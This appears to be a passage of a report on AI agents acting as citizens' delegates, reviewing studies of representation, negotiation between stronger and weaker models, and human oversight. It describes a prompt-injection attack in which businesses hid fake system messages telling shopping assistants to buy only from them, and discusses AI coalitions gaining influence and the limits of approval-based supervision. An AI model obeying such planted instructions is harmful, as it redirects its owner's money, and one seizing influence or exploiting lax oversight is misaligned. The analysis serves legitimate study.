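*Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) argues that requiring a delegate to copy everything its owner would have written is too strict, because two people can word the same view differently without affecting the group's decision. The paper also argues that this standard is too weak in another way, since a small difference in an early message can grow as other people respond to it.

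They therefore judge delegates by the outcome. For any decision procedure, such as a majority vote, they compare

the expected value of the outcome when people take part themselves

with

the expected value of the outcome when delegates replace some or all of them.

The largest difference across the procedures being considered is their measure of how badly the delegates represent people.

Jarrett and colleagues tried this approach on discussions among groups of three to five people in the United Kingdom. Each group considered one of 5,645 political questions, such as whether to introduce a universal basic income. Each participant wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a shared statement, the participants criticized it, and the mediator revised it. Jarrett and colleagues then trained language models on what the participants wrote and concluded that such models could feasibly stand in for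 individuals.

Their standard can still miss an error that matters to one person. If 80 of the 100 voters want to bid for the wells, the nurse's delegate could vote against her wishes without changing the result, but she would still have good reason to complain.

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked people what they thought of being represented. The study had 746 American participants, who each helped divide budgets among four priorities in AI policy. They did so in three ways, in random order:

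- In the direct discussion, the participant debated with four AI agents playing other people.
- In the delegate discussion, an agent asked the participant three questions and then spoke for them.
- In the third process, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone.

Participants rated their satisfaction at an average of 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for delegates and 6.1 for the single model. Anthis and colleagues report that delegates closed 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness between the single model and direct discussion. They also report that delegates closed 68 percent of the satisfaction gap, but on the ten-point rating the figure is only about 53 percent. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, though one complained that his or her agent "was steamrolled".

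These results suggest that people may accept a delegate after a very short interview. But the direct discussion included no other humans, so the study can't show how delegates compare with a town meeting. Participants split evenly when Anthis and colleagues asked them to choose between delegates and a discussion with other people.

Anthis and colleagues also ran thousands of discussions among agents representing simulated people. In one set of 6,000, the final budget overlapped with a simulated person's preferred budget by an average of 75.0 percent when that person had a delegate in the discussion. The average was 68.8 percent for budgets from discussions where the person had no delegate.

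Every ten extra words per message added another 0.36 points. A person who told the delegate to write 100-word messages instead of 5-word ones could gain about 3.4 points, more than half the benefit of having a delegate at all. Less cooperative delegates also had more influence, and so did some AI models. The nurse may lose influence if she asks for brief, polite messages and her neighbor asks for long, stubborn ones.

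In another 1,000 discussions, the agents wrote rules for groups of AI agents instead of dividing a budget. Every group agreed at the earliest opportunity. The simulated people found the rule they most wanted in 90 percent of their own groups' policies, but also in 69 percent of policies from groups without them. Agreement came quickly partly because the task rarely forced anyone to give something up. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to budgets, where more money for one priority means less for another.

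### Standing in for people who don't vote

Delegates might help most when people would otherwise not participate. *Generative AI voting* (2024) tested this with votes from City Idea, a participatory budgeting campaign, in which residents choose how to spend public money. It removed between a quarter and all of the voters whose profiles suggested they were likely to abstain, for example because they had little trust or engagement. AI models then voted in their place.

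Replacing these likely abstainers brought the result closer to the original than replacing randomly chosen voters did. The benefit appeared under voting rules designed to spread the budget fairly among groups of voters. But everyone the experiment removed had voted, and people who don't vote may want different things. Individual errors could also cancel out, making the overall result match well even when individual votes are wrong.

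Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, use a mathematical model to ask when an imperfect delegate is worth having. A delegate starts with an estimate μ of what people in general want. After its owner, who wants θ, tells it something about herself, it expresses on average

λθ + (1 − λ)μ,

where λ rises from 0 to 1 as she reveals more. Revealing more also costs her more time and effort. The group's decision is the average of what the delegates express.

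Suppose one resident wants a monthly water charge of $60, another wants $30, and the AI model assumes that most people want $50. If each resident reveals enough to make λ equal to one half, their delegates submit $55 and $40, and the charge is $47.50. Without delegates, it would have been $45.

Chen and colleagues measure each person's loss as the square of the distance between the decision and what she wanted. The two residents' losses add up to 450 without delegates and 462.5 with them. In this model, delegates can never reduce the total, because the average of people's true preferences already minimizes it. But the resident who wanted $60 loses less with delegates, because the AI model's assumption moves the decision closer to that amount.

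Delegates can still be worthwhile when taking part requires a lot of effort. If attending a meeting takes each resident 10 units of effort and briefing a delegate takes almost none, the total is 470 without delegates and about 462.5 with them. The model also predicts that people will tell their delegates more when they disagree with each other, and leave the effort to others when they agree. Chen and colleagues assumed these effort levels instead of measuring them, so their result shows when delegates could save effort but not how much they save in practice.

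### Delegates that people can't correct midway

A fast delegate may have to make several moves before its owner can intervene. The computer scientist Tom Lenaerts and his colleagues studied this situation with a collective-risk game. Each player starts with 40 units of money and can put up to 4 into a shared fund in each of ten rounds. Players keep whatever money they have left if the fund reaches a target, but risk losing it all otherwise.

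Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, gave groups of six people a target of 120 units and a 90 percent risk of losing everything if they missed it. Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves succeeded, compared with 13 of 15 groups whose members chose a ready-made agent to play for them and 7 of 8 whose members adjusted an agent's rules themselves. One possible reason is that delegating commits people to a plan, so they can't stop contributing in anger when others give little. But with so few groups, chance could explain the difference.

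In a larger experiment, delegation made groups less successful. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied 460 people in groups of four, with a target of 80 units and a 50 percent risk. Participants with delegates decided in advance how much to give in response to the others' last contributions, and when to switch to a second set of rules. They couldn't change these instructions during the game.

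In the first game, 42 of 71 groups with delegates (59 percent) reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 groups that played for themselves (84 percent). The delegates contributed more often, so a lack of generosity doesn't explain the failures. Some groups with delegates gave far too much and others too little. People who played for themselves could see when the fund was falling short and adjust their contributions each round.

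Participants with delegates could write new instructions before a second game. Those whose groups had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose groups had succeeded. This helped correct the average but not the precision, and many groups still missed the target.

The two experiments differed in group size and risk, which may explain the conflicting results. Both also used simple programs that followed fixed rules, and a modern language model might aim better. Lenaerts, in a statement from his university, VUB, calls the idea that people can hand everything over to technology "a dangerous illusion". *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda he co-wrote, still lists as an open question whether delegation makes people more or less cooperative.

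The town could run into the same problem if residents' delegates pledged money toward a $5 million purchase. Pledges of $4.9 million would buy nothing, even if residents were willing to give more. The town could guard against this by having the delegates check the total an hour before the deadline and ask their owners to cover any shortfall.

### A bot for every citizen

Some researchers want delegates to take over much of what legislatures do. This idea has been called *augmented democracy* since at least 2018. *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy* (2024) explains that each citizen would control a separate agent, which might vote on their behalf, rather than everyone sharing one AI politician.

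In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes giving every citizen an AI delegate that reads and votes on each proposed law. Citizens would decide how much freedom to give their delegates and could step in to vote personally. Lavi argues that direct democracy fails in large countries because nobody has time to understand every law, and that delegates would solve this problem. A national vote could then take minutes, although people would still need time to brief their delegates on issues they had never considered.

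Her proposal assumes that developers will first solve the problems of errors, bias and safety in AI models. She also discusses three problems that would remain:

- *Populism.* False stories online could sway millions of delegates at once. Lavi wants separate, slower procedures for basic laws, as constitutions have today.
- *Privacy.* A delegate has to know its owner's political views. Lavi replies that governments and banks already protect important secrets and that people care less about political privacy than they used to. This reply is weak, because a secret ballot also protects people from employers or relatives who might punish them for their votes.
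- *Power.* Someone has to organize the system, and the leaders able to do so would have to give up their own power. Lavi considers this the most serious problem and admits that it makes the proposal almost paradoxical.

*Full-Stack Alignment* addresses speed more directly. In one example, a company's AI system obtains permits for a construction project that displaces many people before they can respond democratically. The paper proposes AI representatives that could negotiate limits with the company in real time. They would work out what the population would consider legitimate, without polling it on each question.

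To do this, the representatives would need to know more than how people voted in the past. *Full-Stack Alignment* describes a method called Moral Graph Elicitation, in which an AI model asks people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. Participants then judge whether following one of these values instead of another would make a person wiser in that situation. Residents who disagree about buying the wells might still agree that whoever decides should consider whether poor households can afford water. In a test with a representative sample of Americans, 89 percent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value didn't win.

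The test was about how ChatGPT should answer difficult personal questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It is evidence that people can accept a shared set of values, but not that an AI representative can apply those values correctly in a fast negotiation. *Full-Stack Alignment* does not settle how representatives could remain legitimate when they act too fast for humans to oversee them in real time.

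Lavi's delegates would be easier to correct, because each has one owner who can say when it misrepresents her. A representative of the whole town would need only one negotiation instead of thousands of votes, but a single resident would have much less power to correct it.

### An opponent that changes its offer

Studies of delegates have measured how similar their opinions are, how closely group results match, and how satisfied people feel, but none of them tested whether a group with delegates could respond in time to a fast opponent. Participants in Anthis and colleagues' study divided a budget among the same four priorities throughout a discussion, and players in the collective-risk games always knew their target, but the investment firm could change the question while the delegates were answering it.

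Suppose the residents' mandates cover any purchase of the wells below $5 million. The firm offers to leave the wells with the town if it can buy the treatment works and the right to set water charges. The mandates don't cover this offer, so the nurse's delegate can either guess what she would want, which is fast but may be wrong, or ask her. If half the town's delegates have to ask, the decision again depends on when people check their messages. Even if only one offer in ten caused this delay, the firm could deliberately keep making offers of that kind.

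Researchers could test this by giving several groups the same wells to defend. Some groups would use delegates, and others would vote directly. An AI opponent would change its offer every few hours, and the researchers would record how soon each group answered. A week later, they would show the participants every decision made in their names and ask which ones they would have approved.

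## Do delegates help if the organization has stronger agents?

The investment firm could give its agents better models or more computing power than the residents can afford. The residents' delegates might then answer every offer in time and still get a bad deal.

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, expects this kind of mismatch to be common. Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could lose influence bit by bit as AI takes over the work that now makes companies and governments depend on them. His argument has four steps:

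1. Individuals are not the only actors with goals. For illustration, he gives them 60 percent of the world's agency, and companies and states 20 percent each.
2. If individuals get AI representatives, companies and states will get them too. He finds it strange to hope for an AI that serves you while expecting none to serve the AI companies or the US government.
3. Whoever spends more on computation will have a stronger representative.
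4. A company's agents can share information and follow one strategy. Individuals' agents serve people who want different things, so they will find it harder to act together.

One objection to the third step is that big companies already hire better lawyers than their customers can, but Kulveit thinks AI would widen the gap. Today both sides of a lawsuit rely on human brains, so a company can't be much cleverer than the best person working on its case. With AI, a customer's cheap model might face the best model available, running with as much computation as the company wants to buy. He bets that the cheap model would lose, but says answering the question requires a theory of bargaining between agents of unequal ability. His group tried to study it with experiments but had to cut them back for lack of funding.

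Suppose the firm spends $10,000 on computation to value the wells, while 8,000 households spend $1 each on their delegates. The households spend $8,000 in total, but most of it buys 8,000 brief readings of the same documents. If they pooled their money, they could buy almost as much analysis as the firm, but they would first have to agree on what to analyze.

Kulveit still wants people to have delegates and co-wrote a paper that recommends developing them. He thinks delegates help at the margin, but that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens. He gives no data for these claims, and his percentages are only illustrative.

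### Can the majority copy a winning strategy?

In 2019, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more hopeful starting point, the *strategy-stealing assumption*. He assumed that if an AI system with its own goals finds a way to gain influence, a group of people with similar resources and AI that serves them could find an equivalent way to gain about as much. The influence has to be flexible, like money, so that people can decide later how to use it.

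In his example, such AI systems control 1 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 percent. If people divide into 99 groups that are each as effective as the AI, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI, so people would keep 99 percent.

Christiano took this reasoning from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. In her model, each player chooses an action, and the players then divide a total of 1 among themselves. The rules treat all players alike. She proved that, for any whole number k above 1, if a coalition knows how its opponents choose their actions and contains at least

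(k − 1)/k

of the players, it can expect to get at least that fraction of the total.

If k is 100, the majority has 99 percent of the players. It splits into 99 groups, each as large as the minority, and each group chooses its actions with the same probabilities as the minority does. Since the rules treat everyone alike, all 100 groups have the same expected share. The minority can therefore expect at most 1 percent, and the rest goes to the majority.

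A small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse. The proof allows for this, because it doesn't require the 99 groups to share secrets with one another. But the guarantee rises in steps as a coalition grows. A coalition with two thirds of the players can expect two thirds of the total, while a reader of Taylor's post pointed out that a slightly smaller one sometimes can't get more than half.

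It is also unclear how to copy a strategy that depends on a player's position. The firm's plan for buying the wells would do little for a town with no wells for sale. The computer engineer Wei Dai raised the further problem that people may be unable to copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand.

Taylor's model also leaves out time, since each player acts once and nobody acts first. If the town learned the firm's method by watching it buy the wells, it would learn too late. But Christiano's assumption requires only that an equally good strategy be open to people, not that they wait and imitate, so the town's delegates could already be watching for sale notices when the wells come on the market.

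### What if the minority is better organized?

Christiano listed 11 ways his assumption could fail, and the ninth is close to Kulveit's fourth step. AI systems may have goals that are easier to state precisely and combine, so they could form one very efficient coalition. People who disagree about what they want might be unable to form 99 equally efficient coalitions.

Simple arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Let m be the minority's share of resources, and let e be how many times more influence it gets from each unit. Its share of influence is then

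em/(em + 1 − m).

| Minority's share of resources | Its influence if it is twice as efficient | Its influence if it is ten times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 9% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% |

A well-organized group with 1 percent of resources remains a small minority even if it is ten times as efficient as the rest, but one that starts with 20 percent, the share Kulveit gives to companies, could dominate.

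The minority could also gain by investing a larger share of its resources in future influence. Christiano noted that people spend most of their resources on other things. If they invest only a tenth of their 99 percent while the AI invests all of its 1 percent, the AI ends up with about 9 percent of the influence. He suggested that a majority could recover some of the lost influence by taxing those who save.

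These gains are more dangerous if they compound. If a coalition's resources grow 10 percent faster each month than everyone else's, its share rises from 1 percent to half in about four years. After 39 months, roughly the time the EU's AI Act took to go from proposal to entry into force, the coalition would hold about 30 percent.

Christiano was not very worried about the ninth failure. He argued that the size of the problem depends on how much efficiency a large coalition gains and how well other people can govern shared projects, and he thought existing ways of governing them were good enough. He concluded that the assumption is close enough to true to be useful. Some of his readers drew the opposite conclusion from the same list of failures.

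Christiano and Kulveit disagree most about institutions. In 2019, he thought that institutions were considerably weaker than people at pursuing their own agendas, and expected this to last for some time. Kulveit thinks companies are weak in this way because their thinking is split among many human brains, which lose information and wait for one another. AI could remove that handicap if copies of one model learn to work together as well as they do in Dwarkesh Patel's imagined firm.

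A majority can also stop a minority from doing something harmful without copying its strategy. The state law that delays sales of waterworks for 10 days helps the town in this way. But somebody has to pass and enforce such a law before the firm buys the wells, which is a job for the kind of institution Kulveit wants.

### What does replying first earn?

Being faster can help an agent even when others have time to answer. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market where AI assistants shop on behalf of customers, and other AI agents represent invented restaurants and building contractors. An assistant can search for businesses, ask them questions, receive proposals and pay for one.

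The assistants strongly favored whoever replied first. They chose the first proposal 60 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that replying first gave a 10- to 30-fold advantage. The smallest advantage was 4.5-fold, when GPT-4.1 hired contractors and chose the first proposal 60 percent of the time and the third 13.3 percent. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always chose the first proposal.

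The stronger models showed little preference for businesses that appeared first in the search results, so they could compare options that arrived together. But they probably accepted the first offer that seemed good enough instead of waiting for others. A firm facing such agents would have more reason to reply quickly than to improve its offer.

If the owner of the wells used one of these assistants, the firm could win by sending an adequate offer within a minute, even if the town would have paid more the next day. This advantage comes from a flaw in the assistant, which the owner could try to correct by telling the assistant to collect bids until a fixed date. The experiment used models from 2025 that could not learn from earlier purchases, so newer assistants may be more likely to wait for better offers.

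Weaker assistants were also easier to cheat. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI model has to read. Some businesses put false system messages in their descriptions, telling the assistant to buy only from them. These attacks often redirected all payments when the assistant ran on GPT-4o or two small open models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4B, but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A resident with a weak delegate might therefore lose everything the delegate is allowed to spend, rather than just pay a slightly higher price.

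### How much does a weaker negotiator lose?

Three experiments measured what happens when one side bargains with a better model.

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over real cars, electronic devices and houses. Each buyer's agent had a budget, each seller's agent knew an estimated wholesale cost, and they could exchange offers for up to 30 rounds. To measure how much people lose by using a weak agent, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed. The strong model was DeepSeek-R1, and the weak ones were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models.

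In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic had AI agents trade its employees' real belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then traded without consulting them, each starting with $100. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, everyone had the strong model Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. The employees carried out the deals from only one run, exchanging goods in 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

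In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply-contract negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew how strong demand was likely to be and the seller didn't. In one part of the study, the strong model GPT-5.2 bargained with the smaller GPT-5-mini. The table compares how each did against GPT-5.2. "Gain" means the total profit the contract creates for both sides.

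| Experiment | When the weaker model buys | When the weaker model sells |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | It pays 1 to 2% more | It receives 7 to 14% less |
| Anthropic | It pays $2.45 more, when the average price is $20.05 | It receives $2.68 less |
| Liang and Xu | Its share of the gain is 35% instead of 38% | Its share of the gain is 48% instead of 62% |

The weaker model did worse in every case, but in two of the three experiments it lost much less as a buyer than as a seller. This is mildly good news for the town, which wants to buy. Paying 2 percent more on a $5 million purchase would cost it $100,000. But the town also has to compete with another buyer, and these studies mostly measured bargaining between one buyer and one seller. The firm's better agents could help it judge how high to bid, but the town can still win by offering more if it values the wells more.

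The stronger model earned more despite taking longer to reach a deal as the seller. When GPT-5.2 sold to GPT-5-mini, negotiations lasted 2.46 rounds on average, compared with 2.03 when their roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 made $931 per deal, while GPT-5-mini made $680. Liang and Xu also found that giving GPT-5.2 more computation for reasoning shortened negotiations but did not change how the two sides divided the gain. This gives little support to Kulveit's bet that extra computation wins better terms, although the evidence comes from one model and one type of contract.

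Patience mattered more than ability. Liang and Xu told each agent what share of the deal's value it would keep after each extra round, which was 90 percent for a patient agent and 40 percent for an impatient one. In negotiations between the two GPT models, the buyer got about 67 percent of the gain when only the buyer was patient and about 26 percent when only the seller was. That difference of about 40 percentage points is more than twice the 17-point difference between a strong buyer facing a weak seller and a weak buyer facing a strong seller.

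A town that can wait may therefore get good terms with a mediocre delegate, and a legal delay could help by preventing the firm from rushing it. But delegates may not notice when they are in a strong position. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) described the two sides' alternatives and time pressure to models in words, and most of the models demanded similar prices whether the seller was strong or weak. Liang and Xu gave their agents exact figures, which may explain why patience had such a large effect in their study.

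The more capable model doesn't always get the better deal, either. Alibaba's best model, Qwen3-Max, was highly capable, but it kept only 27 percent of the gain when it sold to the best models from OpenAI and Google.

### How good does a delegate need to be?

Some weak models made mistakes that patience couldn't offset. The weakest group in Liang and Xu's study produced contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, even though their instructions forbade this. The rate was 0.6 percent for mid-level models and zero for the strongest. Two older models that didn't reason step by step before answering made most of these errors.

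Weak models also broke their mandates. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues, the smallest Qwen model spent more than its budget in about 12 percent of cases, while the better models did so in 3 percent or fewer. Some buyers' agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and then paid more than the list price. If the nurse's delegate told the seller it could support any bid below $5 million, the price would probably be close to $5 million.

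The town can guard against some of these errors with ordinary software that rejects any bid above the limit and never shows the limit to the model. Once a delegate is reliable enough not to make ruinous mistakes, switching to a better model helps less.

Residents' agents would not necessarily be far behind the firm's, because anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimated in late 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The gap may have changed, and the estimate covers only models that companies have released. An AI company can use its newest model before releasing it. Bun's creator, for example, used an unreleased model to translate Bun's code.

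A model's cost could handicap a delegate more than the model's age. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 came out within weeks of each other, but Opus negotiated better prices. The best open models need expensive hardware, so a household that wants to run its delegate on a laptop may have to choose a much smaller model. A town could buy the hardware once and let every resident's delegate use it.

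### Who runs the delegates?

Most people would probably rent a delegate instead of running one themselves. The supplier might then be the very organization that the delegate is supposed to check, or a company with a stake in its success. Suppose the investment firm belongs to the company that hosts the residents' delegates. It could harm them in several ways:

- It could read their mandates, learn that the town will pay up to $5 million, and offer slightly more.
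- It could give them a weaker model than the one its own agents use.
- It could delay their messages by a few minutes, which would be enough to lose a deal if the seller's agent takes the first acceptable offer.
- It could cut them off during the sale.

Anthropic showed how hard it would be for people to notice that a weaker model represented them. Its employees completed a survey before learning which model they had. They rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku, the weaker model, at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a difference that chance could easily explain. The participants were volunteers from an AI company who traded mostly cheap items, and people might look more closely at a large purchase.

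People don't notice that their delegate is weak partly because they make too few deals. Suppose prices vary randomly around an item's fair value by about $10, and a weak delegate costs its owner $2.50 per deal. She would need about 64 deals to clearly distinguish the loss from chance. A town that combined the records of a few hundred residents could detect the loss much sooner. The town could also test delegates on invented negotiations, although a supplier that recognized the tests could provide the better model only for them.

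Suppliers have cut off customers for competitive reasons. In June 2025, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, which makes programming tools. Windsurf had less than a week to adjust and turned to other suppliers. A town that lost access in the middle of a 10-day sale might have even less time.

The town could keep a second supplier ready, or run an open model on its own hardware and accept somewhat worse terms. Habermolt already lets people connect agents they run outside the platform. The town would have to store the residents' mandates somewhere the first supplier doesn't control, because a replacement that had to interview everyone again would lose days. The council could also pass a standing rule that lets the water manager bid up to $5 million if the delegates stop working.

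## Do people still control a delegate that acts at machine speed?

A second supplier would keep the residents' delegates running, but the nurse could still lose control of hers. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions on an ordinary day. It answers other delegates, ranks their proposals, moves small sums of money and votes. It does most of this while she sleeps after a night shift.

Four tests show whether she still controls it:

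- *Mandate:* she sets it herself and understands what it allows.
- *Knowledge:* she learns what it did.
- *Reversal:* she can undo an action before it locks in.
- *Withdrawal:* she can stop using it at a cost she can bear.

The reversal test applies the response-time test to the delegate instead of the investment firm. If the nurse reads a weekly report, she may learn of an action seven days late. If she then needs a day to decide and a day to undo it, she can be sure of reversing only actions that take more than nine days to become irreversible.

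The four ways of dividing the work, from adviser to standing proxy, do very differently on these tests:

| Arrangement | Mandate | Knowledge | Reversal | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Hardly needed, because she decides everything | She sees every decision, but not what the summary left out | Nothing happens without her | Easy, though she has more to read |
| Draft and ratify | Must cover the negotiation | She sees the final text, but perhaps not the options the delegates dropped | She can vote no before the text takes effect | Possible until she ratifies |
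| Mandate with a veto window | Must cover the negotiation and the vote | Depends on whether she reads the notice in time | Works if enough people object before the window closes | Stops later votes |
| Standing proxy | Must cover everything the delegate might meet | She reads about it afterwards | Works only for actions that lock in slowly | Stops the next action, but not the last one |

Withdrawing a delegate can put a voter at a disadvantage even when the rules allow it. If the other 99 voters keep their delegates, the nurse has to negotiate against software that answers in seconds, or let it settle matters without her.

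### The right to decide and the power to decide

Owners and managers had this problem long before AI. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over what it does. The board may follow the top executives, who often approve whatever their divisions propose.

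In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) each try to learn which of several projects is best. If the principal finds out, she chooses her favorite and overrules the agent if necessary. If she doesn't, she approves the agent's proposal, because she might do worse by guessing. The agent then has real authority, although the principal keeps the right to decide.

Let E be the chance that the principal learns enough to choose, and e the chance that the agent does. Her best project is worth B to her, and the agent's favorite is worth αB on average, where α measures how far their aims agree. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, she can expect

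EB + (1 − E)eαB.

Suppose the nurse's best option in each decision is worth $100 to her, and her delegate finds its own favorite option 90 percent of the time. The table shows what happens when more decisions arrive and she can study only one in 20 instead of half.

| How much the delegate's choice is worth to her | If she studies half the decisions | If she studies one in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of her best option | $86 | $73 |
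| 30% of her best option | $64 | $31 |

In both rows, the share of decisions she really makes falls from 50 percent to 5. She loses little of the value if the delegate's goals nearly match hers, and more than half if they don't. But a person who has stopped studying the decisions will find it hard to tell which row she is in.

Aghion and Tirole show that a firm does best when its boss has slightly too many subordinates to supervise, because people work harder on proposals when she is less likely to overrule them. This reason for overloading the boss is much weaker for an AI delegate, which can read all the documents whether or not its owner plans to overrule it. But they also argue that urgent decisions move real authority to the subordinate because the boss has no time to investigate, and that applies fully to an AI delegate.

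They also consider a boss who lets the agent act first but can reverse the result at a cost. She will reverse it only if the loss is larger than that cost. If undoing an action costs the nurse $50 in time and fees, she has no reason to reverse a $40 mistake. If her delegate made 100 such mistakes, she would lose $4,000 and still have no reason to reverse any one of them, though she would have good reason to stop using the delegate.

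### How much freedom should a delegate have?

A person can set a range of permitted actions and let the delegate choose freely within it, instead of approving each action. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, trace the theory of such ranges to a 1977 model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which the agent knows more than the principal but is biased in one direction. Widening the range lets the agent use more of what he knows, but it also lets his bias affect his choice more.

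Suppose the right bid for the wells is equally likely to be anywhere from $4 million to $6 million. Only the delegate can work out the right figure, but left to itself it would always bid $400,000 too much, perhaps because its developer trained it on sales to desperate buyers. The residents want to minimize the average squared error, so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount.

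In Holmström's model, the best rule in this case is a cap equal to the highest possible right bid minus the bias, or $5.6 million. The delegate reaches the cap whenever the right bid is above $5.2 million. The right bid then lies between $5.2 million and $6 million and averages $5.6 million, so the cap is the best single bid for those cases.

The next table gives the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) for three sizes of bias.

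| Delegate's bias | Always bid $5 million | Let the delegate choose freely | Best cap | Let the delegate choose below the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $577,000 | $100,000 | $5.9 million | $97,000 |
| $400,000 | $577,000 | $400,000 | $5.6 million | $343,000 |
| $800,000 | $577,000 | $800,000 | $5.2 million | $547,000 |

If the bias reaches $1 million, the residents should give the delegate no freedom and simply bid $5 million.

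Requiring approval for every bid helps only if the residents investigate. If they approve whatever the delegate proposes, they make the same errors as if it chose freely, and they also spend time voting. If they work out the right bid themselves, they avoid those errors but may lose the wells in the meantime. A cap is better than either when delay does serious harm and the residents know roughly how the delegate's bids are biased.

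*Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) gives conditions under which it is best to let the agent choose freely within a single continuous range, and shows that they hold when the agent's preferences are close enough to the principal's. Ball and Gao find an exception when the agent has to spend effort to learn anything. The principal may then do better by banning the choice the agent would make if he stayed ignorant, which gives the agent a reason to investigate.

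That result is relevant to AI delegates because the agents on Habermolt seemed to fall back on a default opinion when they knew little about their users. But the ban works only if it makes ignorance unpleasant for the agent, and a language model might just choose the nearest permitted answer.

The theory also assumes that people know the direction and size of the bias. A cap of $5.6 million does not stop a delegate from bidding too little, or from bidding the right amount for the wrong property.

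People may also misjudge which decisions belong in the mandate. *Designing Algorithmic Delegates* (Greenwood, Levy and colleagues, 2025) studies delegates that act without anyone reviewing their choices. A person decides whether to hand over a task based on the features she can see, so she must treat tasks that look alike to her the same way. As a result, she may hand over too much or too little.

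For example, the nurse might let her delegate settle anything that costs her less than $20. It handles the routine matters in this group better than she would. But 5 percent of them also commit the town to long contracts, which she would handle much better:

| | Her average loss if she decides | Her average loss if the delegate decides |
|---|---|---|
| Routine matters (95%) | $3 | $1 |
| Long contracts (5%) | $5 | $20 |
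| All matters under $20 | $3.10 | $1.95 |

Handing over the whole group is sensible if she can't tell the two kinds of contract apart. If the delegate labeled the long contracts, she could handle those herself and cut her average loss to $1.20. The labels would help her more than a tighter spending limit would.

### Twenty checks a day

Suppose 1 percent of the delegate's 1,000 daily actions misrepresent the nurse, so it makes ten mistakes a day. Each evening she checks 20 actions chosen at random. The chance that she sees at least one mistake is about

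1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18 percent.

On average she would find her first mistake after five or six days, and by then the delegate would have made more than 50. She would need to check about 260 actions a day to have a 95 percent chance of finding a mistake that day, which would take more than four hours at a minute each.

This calculation is generous because it assumes she recognizes every mistake she looks at. Tomašev and colleagues want researchers to establish how many AI agents one expert can oversee before tiredness causes too many errors. Experience with programming agents suggests the number may be small.

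### How do people supervise agents now?

By default, Anthropic's Claude Code used to ask users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97 percent of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless.

To find out whether people notice harmful requests, the company arranged an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced one request. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent once they had answered 50 or more requests.

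If the nurse recognized mistakes as rarely as these testers did, her chance of catching one in 20 checks would fall from 18 percent to less than 3 percent. The comparison is rough, because the testers were working on someone else's project and may have cared less about it than she would about her own vote. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing these requests with an automatic check.

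People pay more attention to some approval requests than others. Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. Some of these rejections were probably revisions, since a plan invites changes more than a single command does. Still, the difference suggests that people will do more real supervising if they review a delegate's intentions a few times a day than if they review its actions one by one.

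Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes as people gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent among people who had used it for about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for new users.

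Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. In its view, new users approve each step and rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users watch the work and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder was less impressed, and reported that experienced users don't intervene much more often than new ones. Both interpretations fit the figures, because neither rate shows whether people interrupted at the right moments.

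People were also involved less often when the work was harder. On Anthropic's public interface, where other companies build their own agents, people had some involvement in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but 67 percent on complex ones. Checking each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

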